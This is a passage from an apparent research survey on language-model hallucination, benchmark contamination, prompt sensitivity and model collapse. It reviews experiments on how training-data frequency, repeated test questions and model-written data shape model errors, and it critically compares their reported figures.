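Liu and colleagues try to unify only the definitions of hallucination. They ask researchers to specify a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy, the rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. An output is a hallucination if any of its claims is false under those choices.

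For example, suppose a user asks for the capital of Freedonia and supplies a document that says Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. If the policy is that documents override everything else, the answer "Freedstadt" is a hallucination. A further claim that Freedonia has two million people counts as unknown, because the document doesn't give a population.

Liu and colleagues call hallucination "inaccurate world modeling", which suggests that its cause is an inaccurate picture of the world inside the model. They exclude cases in which the model internally represents its uncertainty but has been trained to give confident answers. Their formal definition can't exclude these cases, because it depends only on the claims in the output. A model trained to guess a birthday because guessing raises benchmark scores makes the same false claim as a model that has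 encoded the wrong birthday. Liu and colleagues also accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfidence. The definition helps decide which outputs count as hallucinations, but it doesn't show whether an inaccurate internal picture caused them.

The definition covers the other failures only where they involve false statements. If a model gives contradictory answers to two wordings of a question, at least one answer is false, but the definition applies to each output separately and doesn't cover the inconsistency between them. The jackrabbits in the ninth-generation model's output about architecture might count as a hallucination relative to the prompt. A later model's omission of a rare fact would not count, because leaving out a fact is not a false claim. A correct answer that a model remembers from a leaked test would not count either.

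Liu and colleagues also argue against treating hallucination as mainly a calibration problem, because better calibration can remove a hallucination without correcting the error behind it. For example, a model operating a web page might have an internal picture of the page that lacks the "Submit" button. If the model were well calibrated, it might report that it was unsure how to continue. It would then avoid making a false statement but still fail the task.

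### Frequent patterns that override the prompt

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on common text than on rare text, even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tests five models on 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 put likely sentences into a cipher with 21% accuracy and unlikely ones with 11%. It translated into the most common version of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare version with 23%. The researchers claimed that rare cases are harder for models, not that models cannot do them.

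Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks until the researchers made the tasks harder. For instance, it sorted ordinary lists well in either direction, but when every word began with "i", it sorted them much better alphabetically than in reverse.

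Unlike these experiments, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed the training data. The researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of similar statements, one of which appeared more often. They used random tokens, but a natural-language equivalent is "Happy New Year" and the rarer "Happy Groundhog Day". If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common statement has overshadowed the rare one. The researchers varied the ratio of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1. The rate of such errors, relative to correct recall of the common statement, rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount. Larger models made more of these errors, so weak general capability is an unlikely explanation. However, varying the ratio alone does not distinguish competition between the statements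 from the rarity of one of them, because the ratio rises both when the common statement gains copies and when the rare one loses them.

The most detailed test on recent commercial models comes from Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their theory, a prompt activates both a correct line of inference and a tempting shortcut, and the answer depends on how common each was in training:

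odds of the shortcut answer ≳ (training frequency of shortcut ÷ training frequency of correct path) × (strength of shortcut's prediction ÷ strength of correct path's prediction)

The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two paths, which is close to assuming the override that the theory is supposed to explain. A more general version lets the prompt change the relative weight by a limited factor, and the more frequent path still outweighs the other if its advantage in frequency is large enough.

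The paper's main test has 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, adds a fact that rules one of them out, and asks which person it is. The paper's example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because special relativity is strongly associated with him.

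The researchers tested four model families, each at two levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was used to help write the questions, to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. They also asked the models about the decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low reasoning level, got both facts right for 76% of the questions but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of its errors. For every model, at most 5.5% of the errors came from questions where it got both facts wrong, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of the mistakes.

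It is less clear that frequency explains the errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and there were no errors in six of the eight settings. The tempting association remained, so it cannot be very strong, and the original errors may show only that models often fail to recall a fact unless someone asks for it directly. Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest the shortcut is a specific association, such as one between a person and an award. They did not measure how often any association appeared in training, and they describe their evidence as behavioural.

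They also wrote 500 everyday questions in which an obvious choice violates a practical constraint, and error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. A well-known question of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance in that example from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. In all seven models they tested, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The need to bring the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the models this shift was too small to change the answer at short distances. This fits the idea that a common association competes with the prompt.

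But a test can overstate a model's ability if the constraint applies in every question. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removed the constraint. All ten models they tested on the pairs were more likely to apply a constraint that was absent than to miss one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 made essentially no errors when the constraint applied, but took the unnecessary precaution in 18% of trials when it didn't. A low error rate on the 500 everyday questions might therefore reflect a habit of caution. Under the frequency account, that habit could come from another common pattern in training, but unless someone identifies the pattern in advance, the account could explain either kind of error after the fact.

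Learned associations may also cause only a minority of ordinary factual errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, blocked the flow of information inside a model from the name in a question to the place where the model produces its answer. They counted a wrong answer as associated with the name if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers met this standard. Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, but even there other errors outnumbered them by more than two to one.

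A model can also favour an answer that is popular in general. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40–70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. That range is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if correct answers were of typical popularity, a random wrong answer would be more popular than the correct one about half the time.

The frequency account fits prompt sensitivity better than the other two proposals. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite school arithmetic problems in common and uncommon words, and kept only versions that three human annotators agreed had the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in uncommon ones. However, the paper estimated word frequencies from public text, not from the models' training data, and uncommon words may also make a problem more awkward to read.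 Rare words also do not always reduce accuracy. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tests grammatical judgements, replacing common words with very rare ones reduced average accuracy from 80.4% to 65.8% on one kind of passive sentence, but accuracy on causative sentences barely changed, from 73.8% to 74.1%.

Contamination only partly fits the description of these failures as repeated text overriding the prompt. According to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), a model that has memorised a test item should do better on its original wording than on a paraphrase. The repeated text helps the model by supplying the right answer, so it doesn't override the prompt. An override would appear only if someone changed the question and the model still gave the old answer.

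*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes how, in model collapse, later models may increasingly emphasize patterns that were already common in earlier models' output. Frequent patterns can speed up the loss of variety, but collapse can happen without them, since sampling can remove facts even when all are equally common.

### From description to cause

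The description "the output distribution differs from the right one" fits every error on a question with one right answer. The right distribution gives that answer a probability of 1, so any model that might get it wrong has a different distribution. On open-ended tasks, a critic can make the description fit an output they dislike by choosing a target distribution that makes that output less likely.

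The description becomes testable if researchers fix the target and the measure of confidence in advance, because a model can then make errors and still count as calibrated. But this stricter version no longer covers every failure. It leaves out contamination, for example.

Hu and colleagues' best reply is that diagnosing a failure can be useful without identifying its cause. Their example is a model that settles on a medical diagnosis too early. If it is too confident in the diagnosis, developers should make its confidence in individual claims more accurate. If its confidence is reasonable but it answers anyway, they should train it to ask questions or abstain. If it favours common illnesses over other plausible ones, they should widen the range of diagnoses it considers. The framework separates these cases and suggests a measurement for each. Hu and colleagues say they don't expect one solution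 to fix all four types.

They are less convincing when they call separate remedies "patches, not cures". They argue that looking up facts in a database doesn't make a model better at judging what it knows, and that a system that sends each question to a specialised model must itself judge which one to use. Both points are reasonable, but any component that makes decisions under uncertainty can be miscalibrated in this sense, so finding miscalibration in several components doesn't show that they fail for the same reason.

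Each proposal would become a causal claim if it predicted the result of an intervention:

| Proposal | Intervention | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Reward accurate confidence in post-training, while keeping the model's knowledge the same | Fewer confident falsehoods, more stable answers across wordings and more varied synthetic data | Only the confidence scores improve |
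| Inaccurate picture of the world | Give the model documents that contain the missing facts | A large drop in false answers to factual questions, but little change in errors about what a program will do | Equal improvement on both |
| Frequent patterns | Add copies of a common statement while keeping the number of copies of a rare one fixed | More errors on the rare statement, greater sensitivity to wording and faster loss of the rare statement in later generations | Only the errors on the rare statement increase |

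Liu and colleagues made the prediction about documents, but only for hallucination. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing the first part of the prediction about frequent patterns. To test for a common cause, researchers would also have to reword the prompts and train a second generation of models on the same models' output.

Hu and colleagues' account suggests an easier test of miscalibration. They argue that base models are often well calibrated but that post-training damages their calibration, and they cite evidence that each stage reduces the variety of a model's output. If the same damage causes prompt sensitivity, each stage should also make the model's answers more sensitive to changes in the prompt.

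## Experiments that repeat facts or test questions in training

How often a sentence appears in training affects both hallucination and contamination. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it, and the model has to guess at those. A model that has seen a test question many times may answer it from memory and get a score that overstates its ability. Researchers can set the number of copies, so their experiments can show that repetition changes the model's answers.

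### Repeating facts

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared. They drew the number of copies of each true fact from a Pareto distribution, so most facts had few copies and a handful had very many. They then sampled the training text at random from all the copies. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could vary the singleton share across almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Bell-shaped distributions, which gave most facts a similar number of copies, covered much less of that range.

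The first models were bigrams, which choose each item by looking only at the item before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, which listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new records. It could produce a false record by combining details from different films. After "drama", for example, it might pick the year of any drama in the training records. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

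The lower bound on the hallucination rate is the singleton share minus miscalibration, so a rate of 50% with a singleton share of 100% is possible only if miscalibration is about 0.5 or more. Miscalibration rose with the singleton share in these models. But some errors occurred because the bigram model could use only one previous item, so the slope of the line probably won't hold for better models. Models that used more previous items hallucinated less, although the relationship had the same general form.

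Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further) four existing transformers, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When it was low, the models learned faster and hallucinated less, meaning they made fewer false statements in biographies they wrote freely. The researchers separately measured errors in prompted recall, such as completing a sentence about a named person's birthday.

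Miao and Kearns also added miscalibration on purpose. In one run, they trained T5-Small on text with a singleton share of about 28%, and for the last third of training they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The repeated examples then made up about a third of what the model saw, so it learned to produce them far more often than they occurred in the original data. Miao and Kearns think this moved probability away from uncertain statements, where unseen truths and plausible falsehoods look alike.

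Repetition has to be uneven to reduce hallucination. In the bigram experiments, duplicating 312 of the 5,000 records halved hallucination in some cases, but duplicating every record had no effect because it doubled all the counts and left the probabilities the same.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 40% figure:

- Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models improved only when the repetition came early, and then by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four. Most current language models are built more like GPT-2 than T5.
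- The paper's introduction reports significant reductions in 6 of 8 configurations, but the significance tests it describes compare miscalibration before and after the repetition. They don't test the change in hallucination.
- Prompted recall stayed at about its earlier level after the repetition began, while without repetition it kept improving. The model gave up some gains in recall for fewer false statements in free writing.

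The GPT-2 result doesn't contradict the theorem. Miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, but a model can hallucinate much more often than that minimum. A model that gives too much probability to falsehoods is also miscalibrated.

Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts. That would make its output less varied, and a second model trained on this output would be more likely to miss the other facts. Uneven repetition might therefore reduce hallucination in the first model but speed up model collapse in the second, though their experiments did not train a model on another model's output.

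### Repeating test questions

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on text that included questions from seven benchmarks. They inserted some questions up to 144 times and left out 10,000 others. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the effect of contamination. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models of four sizes. Size is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

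| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 81 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 93 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 92 | 95 |

These models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio named Chinchilla after the model that popularized it. Recent models usually train on much more text per parameter, which weakens the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no detectable effect at fifteen times the ratio. The effect was stronger in larger models when all of them trained on the same 7 billion tokens, with four copies adding 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

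Later experiments found the same pattern. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies of a question added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the model of similar size in the table. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted identical material into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. In the longer runs, memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies. In the shorter runs, even one copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

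Models can also forget leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions only during an early part of training, then continued with clean text. After another five times the Chinchilla amount of training, the model's advantage on the leaked questions had disappeared, even for those inserted 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when they instead kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, so forgetting depends on new text as well as on more training. They also added four benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, using four copies of each question. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

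One contributor to forgetting is weight decay, a common part of the training algorithm that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the strength of the decay is λ, the contribution of an old update shrinks over T steps to:

remaining share = (1 − γλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−γλT)

For example, with γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot questions faster than this formula implies, and that stronger decay sped up forgetting. They used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had forgotten the first 10%. These figures don't measure forgetting directly, because an early example can also affect later training.

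The timing of the copies matters too. Wei and colleagues found that a model retained almost nothing from material inserted only in the first quarter of training, and retained more from copies concentrated in the last quarter than from copies spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training. These results may be compatible, because Bordt and colleagues scattered their copies at random instead of putting all the copies of a question at the end, then compared questions whose copies happened to fall early, late or evenly.

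### Changing the leaked questions

By altering leaked questions, researchers can tell whether a model has memorised the answers or learned how to solve that kind of problem.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, fine-tuned two vision-language models on benchmark questions about images for one to three passes. They then edited the images so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing a speed limit sign from 35 to 45. The edits often made the relevant detail easier to see, and the models without this fine-tuning scored 1 to 32 points higher on the altered questions. All 24 fine-tuned versions in the main tests scored 3 to 43 points lower on the altered questions than on the originals.

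Contamination made some models much worse at answering slightly altered versions of the questions they had trained on. One version of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99% on the original questions but 56% on the altered ones, where the clean model scored 78%. The accuracy figures don't establish why. The model may have repeated the memorised answers, or the fine-tuning may have damaged its ability to interpret images.

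This damage may occur even without an inflated score. Park and colleagues also mixed one benchmark into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained another model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, on the mixture for a single pass. It scored 52% on the original questions, the same as the clean model, but 50% on the altered ones, where the clean model scored 56%. That difference is 28 questions out of 440, so it is weaker evidence than the larger drops.

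The text-only experiments also link contamination to prompt sensitivity. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on models pretrained with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to the level of an uncontaminated model, no matter how many copies were in the training data. It fell equally far when they kept the wording but changed the numbers. The drop after rewording is prompt sensitivity by definition, and contamination caused it by raising the score on the original wording.

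In another experiment, models trained on test questions did worse on changed versions of those questions than on questions they had never seen. The test, WinoGrande, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, a model might have to decide what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" and in the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". Wei and colleagues put only one sentence from each leaked pair into the training data. The models did worse on the missing partners than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. They also did worse on leaked questions in a new format than on unseen questions. When the leaked version was multiple choice and the test asked the model to fill in a blank, accuracy fell as the number of leaked copies rose.

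Other results are harder to fit with pure memorisation. In Singh's multiple-choice experiment, the gain from leaked answers was almost as large on paraphrased questions as on the original ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compares fine-tuning on exact test questions, on close variants and on clean data. In the longer of two training runs, these were the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B:

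| Fine-tuning data | Questions in the leaked part of the test | Questions in the untouched part |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 60 | 59 |
| Close variants | 74 | 69 |
| Exact questions | 99 | 66 |

Training on close variants of some test questions improved the model's results on the other questions almost as much as on those questions, so the model had learned something about the test as a whole. In a shorter run with another model, Olmo-3-7B, training on close variants had no such benefit.

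The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. A model that has memorised a long worked solution may need the original wording to start it correctly, whereas Singh's models only had to choose among four options. Also, the Qwen model could already solve many of the questions before fine-tuning, unlike the small models trained from scratch. Contamination can therefore cause prompt sensitivity, depending on the task and on how the model learned the answers.

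The experiments with altered questions also suggest that repetition does not always reduce hallucination. Repeating an item in training usually reduces errors on that item, but it can increase errors on very similar items. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their work on overshadowing, where models gave common statements in place of rarer ones that resembled them.

### One factor with opposite effects

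An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows most directly how repeating test questions and their answers in training can reduce hallucination and increase contamination. They inserted some questions from PopQA, a test of general knowledge, into the training text, each followed by its answer, and then had the models write the answers. Models answered more questions correctly when the training text contained more copies, but the copies also made the score a worse measure of how many other facts the models knew.

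Wei and colleagues also inserted biographies of invented people into the same models, so their results allow a comparison between ordinary facts and leaked tests:

| Change in training | Recall of inserted biographies | Advantage on leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| More copies | Better | Larger |
| Larger model | Better | Larger |
| More other text, same number of copies | Worse | Smaller |
| Copies placed early instead of late | Worse | Smaller |

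In every row, better recall of facts comes with a larger advantage on leaked questions. If better recall means fewer false statements, then among models that differ mainly in how well they retain their training text, those with the most inflated scores would hallucinate least about the repeated facts. Hallucination and contamination would then be negatively correlated even though they have a common cause.

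That negative correlation could easily disappear in a comparison of real models. For example, some developers train their models to abstain, which lowers hallucination without removing leaked questions from the training data. The lack of a positive correlation is therefore weak evidence against a common cause.

But repeating facts and repeating test questions may be separate factors, because extra copies of one don't teach the model the other. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, including one on invented facts and one on leaked benchmarks, so they checked whether the experiments affected each other. They took a partly trained model, replaced about 1% of its next training data with the material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all ten. The material for one experiment had no significant effect on the outcomes of the others. This also gives no sign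 that leaked questions crowd out facts. Xu and colleagues' memory theorem allows that effect but does not require it to be noticeable.

The common cause would therefore have to change the retention of facts and test questions together. Model size and the total amount of training text both do this in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Removing duplicates from the whole training set could also do it. The number of copies of a single item can do it only if that item is both a fact and a test question, as in PopQA.

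These experiments come close to measuring both failures in the same model, but they measured recall of facts instead of hallucination. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, an algorithm checked the model's knowledge every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often the invented facts appeared. The final model answered 25% of questions about them correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the other answers were confident falsehoods. When Wei and colleagues gave a model only a person's name and asked for that person's identification number, it tended to continue with a generic statement, which is a failure of recall but not necessarily a hallucination. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination directly, but not the effect of leaked tests.

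The models that Wei and colleagues trained are public, so other researchers could fill this gap. For each number of copies, they could sort the answers about biographies into true, false and noncommittal, and compare the share of false answers with the advantage on leaked questions. If the opposite-effects account is right, false answers should fall as the advantage grows. If both rose, that would be evidence against the account. This might happen if a model learned from a few copies to state a birthday for everyone but did not learn the right dates.

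Varying the wording of the copies could also separate the two effects. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of the biographies and of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With many copies, the larger of these models recalled details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact copies, but the models trained on paraphrases failed to answer the original MMLU questions. The comparison is not clean, because the biographies and the test differ in more than their wording, but it suggests that varied repetition can improve recall of facts without inflating test scores to the same extent.

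## Experiments with model-written training data

Researchers have repeated parts of the training text, and they have also varied how much of it comes from other models. Model collapse is by definition a result of training on model-written text, so the open question is whether such text also makes a model state more falsehoods and react more to the wording of a prompt. If one change in the data affected all three failures, it could be a common cause.

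### False answers and prompt formats

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, looked for both effects in Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model that already follows instructions. For each generation, they took 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The previous model wrote continuations for a fixed 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages, and the next model trained on these continuations and any remaining real passages. Over about 15 generations, each new model answered 100 questions in each of five MMLU subjects: global facts, world religions, and high-school geography, US history and world history.

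At first, accuracy held fairly steady. Then more of the answers were false, though they stayed well formed. This second stage came late with a 25% share, around the middle with 50%, and within the first few generations with 100%. The 100% run then reached a third stage, in which accuracy approached chance and the model wrote repetitive or meaningless text.

One question was what the Spanish wanted in America, and the right answer was to expand their territory. In the run with 25% synthetic data, the model chose this answer at generation 4 with a probability of 0.945, but at generation 6 it chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936. With 50% synthetic data, it had already switched to the wrong answer by generation 4, and with 100% it was writing fragments such as "a brutal and brutal spectacle". The confident false answers count as hallucinations under even the narrowest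 definition. However, the example is flawed because the paper lists a wrong answer from the unmodified model in the 100% run and the right answer in the other two, although all three runs began with the same model.

The researchers also compared three prompt formats on the US history questions, with half the training data synthetic. Zero-shot prompts gave the question and lettered options. Few-shot prompts put three solved examples first. Short-answer prompts asked for a short answer and listed the options without letters. The model failed by about generation 6 with few-shot prompts, by about generation 7 with zero-shot prompts, and at about generation 8 with short-answer prompts. The model was therefore prompt-sensitive for a few generations, when its ability to answer depended on the question's format.

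The few-shot format probably didn't fail first just because it was the hardest, since solved examples usually help a model. Keisha and colleagues suggest that the examples gave a deteriorating model more surface patterns to copy. Training on passages of only 64 tokens may also have damaged the model's handling of long prompts, whether a person or a model wrote them. That would affect few-shot prompts most, because they are the longest of the three formats.

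The paper doesn't describe a run on human text alone, which would help to decide between the explanations and show how many of the false answers came just from training an assistant on encyclopedia text. The faster decline at higher synthetic shares suggests that synthetic data caused at least part of the increase. The researchers compared the prompt formats at only one share, so there is no similar evidence for them.

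Some of the paper's reported numbers are inconsistent. It gives mean accuracies of 0.72, 0.58 and 0.41 for the three formats, but none exceeds 0.35 in its graph. One appendix also defines the mixing share as the proportion of human text instead of model-written text. This is probably a mistake, because the run labelled 100% would then have contained only human text and still declined fastest. The comparison of formats is unaffected, because the share there was 50%. A more serious limitation is that all the results come from one small model, and the result about formats comes from one school subject.

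### A shortcut that synthetic data did not strengthen

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to strengthen a known shortcut in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for this task, tend to predict that the second sentence follows when it only reuses words from the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for pairs like "The teacher thanked the student" and "The student thanked the teacher". The HANS test contains many pairs that expose this shortcut and two similar ones.

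The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to write new sentence pairs and other copies to classify pairs. They then trained the classifiers further on up to 73,080 real or synthetic pairs. If synthetic data strengthened the shortcut, scores on MultiNLI would rise while scores on HANS fell. This pattern appeared clearly at only one of six starting points, which ranged from a classifier with no training on the task to one trained on all 391,722 real pairs. However, real pairs usually raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than synthetic pairs did.

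The effect may have been weak because the shortcut worked about equally well in the synthetic and real data. Complete word overlap was more common in the synthetic data, both among pairs where the second sentence follows from the first (3.9%, compared with 1.6% in the real data) and among the other pairs. Of all the pairs with complete overlap, 92% of the synthetic ones and 90% of the real ones had the answer "yes". When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the pairs that expose it fell towards zero.

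HANS is only an approximate measure of prompt sensitivity. A model fails on HANS by ignoring a change in meaning, whereas a prompt-sensitive model reacts to a change that doesn't affect the meaning. The experiment used only one generation of synthetic data. Still, it shows that synthetic data does not always make a model less robust, and that the patterns in the data matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

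### Larger models

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on text the models had generated themselves. They used OLMo-2 base models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens and was then trained on them. The researchers also tried starting the generated text with 0, 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

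On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people typed into Google, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 29.0% to between 26.0% and 27.8%. The larger model's fell from 34.5% to between 32.0% and 33.0%. Some of the wrong answers may not have been hallucinations, because the test counts only right answers.

Unlike the Gemma experiment, this one included runs on human text. The larger model averaged 65.3% on six tests both before and after one round of training on a billion tokens of curated real text, and 64.5% after one round on its own text. Training on the real text still lowered its MMLU score by about four points.

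The OLMo-2 models declined much less steeply than Gemma did, although they trained on about two thousand times as much synthetic text per generation, so the amount of text can't explain the difference. Other possible explanations are that the OLMo-2 models were larger, which may have made them more robust, that they went through fewer generations, and that they were base models with no assistant training to lose.

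Lost variety did not clearly explain the decline either, since Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relation between the variety of the synthetic text and the models' scores. But when GPT-4o compared synthetic passages with passages from the original pretraining data, it chose the originals at least 77% of the time, and that share grew with each round.

Training a model on its own text can also raise its scores. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had base models write text without a prompt, then trained them on it at a very low learning rate. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although its largest gain in mathematics soon faded. LLaMA-3.2-1B improved only on comprehension tests and got worse at code. Qwen also learned more from its own text than from text by larger models. The researchers think such training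 brings out abilities that a model already has.

In a separate experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, training Pythia models on their own text reduced word-for-word recall of passages by more than 95%, while benchmark scores held steady or improved. Synthetic data might therefore weaken the memorisation that inflates scores on leaked tests. However, the experiment did not test recall of leaked questions, and training on new human text also makes models forget.

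### How much synthetic data is too much

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data containing up to 50% synthetic examples. They concluded that up to 20% synthetic data is safe and that damage accelerates beyond 30%.

These thresholds are unreliable because the paper's figures are inconsistent. After one round with 30% synthetic data, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scores 19.3% on school mathematics in one table and 23.8% in another, from the same starting score of 24.1%. The paper's formula for the safe share gives about 16% for the largest model and 11% for the smallest, but the text gives 27% and 15%.

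The conflicting mathematics scores also undermine the paper's claim that calibration worsens before accuracy does. If the model scored 23.8%, its accuracy had barely changed when its calibration worsened, but if it scored 19.3%, both worsened in the same round. Performance on all five tasks declined as the synthetic share rose, which is plausible for unfiltered data, but Du and colleagues have not established at what share the decline becomes serious.

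A single threshold is unlikely in any case, because the type of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports large-scale experiments with web text that a model had rephrased and textbook-style text that a model had written. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original web text reached the same average penalty on held-out text 5 to 10 times faster than original text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than the original, and textbook-style text alone gave notably worse predictions on many kinds of text. The experiments cover one generation, and they measure prediction rather than whether the models stated fewer falsehoods.

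In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues used collapsebench, their software for running standardized collapse experiments, to study repeated rounds of continued pretraining. Accuracy fell consistently when a high share of the training text was synthetic. Curating the synthetic text reduced the decline but didn't remove it.

### Damage that average scores miss

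A model's predictions can get worse while a standard measure of their quality improves. *Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) tracked perplexity and entropy in models trained repeatedly on their own text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and its natural logarithm is the average penalty per token. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it equals the average penalty the model would receive if its probabilities were correct.

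In five runs on simple children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4, and perplexity rose above five times its lowest value at a median of generation 6. The two-generation gap depends partly on these thresholds, since a fivefold rise is a high bar. A run with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text shows more directly that entropy falls before perplexity rises. Over the first two generations, entropy was already falling while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0.

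Putting both quantities on the same scale gives a rough check of calibration, because in a calibrated model the expected and actual penalties should match. Zhang measured them on different sets of text, but they nearly matched in the original GPT-2:

| Generation | Expected penalty | Actual penalty | Expected penalty, with 10% real text | Actual penalty, with 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
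| 0 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 1.69 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.91 | 1.79 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 5.34 | 2.21 | 3.39 |

In the ordinary run, the model became far more confident than its predictions justified. Mixing in 10% real text kept the actual loss close to its starting value, but much of the overconfidence remained, and a researcher who checked only perplexity would have missed it.

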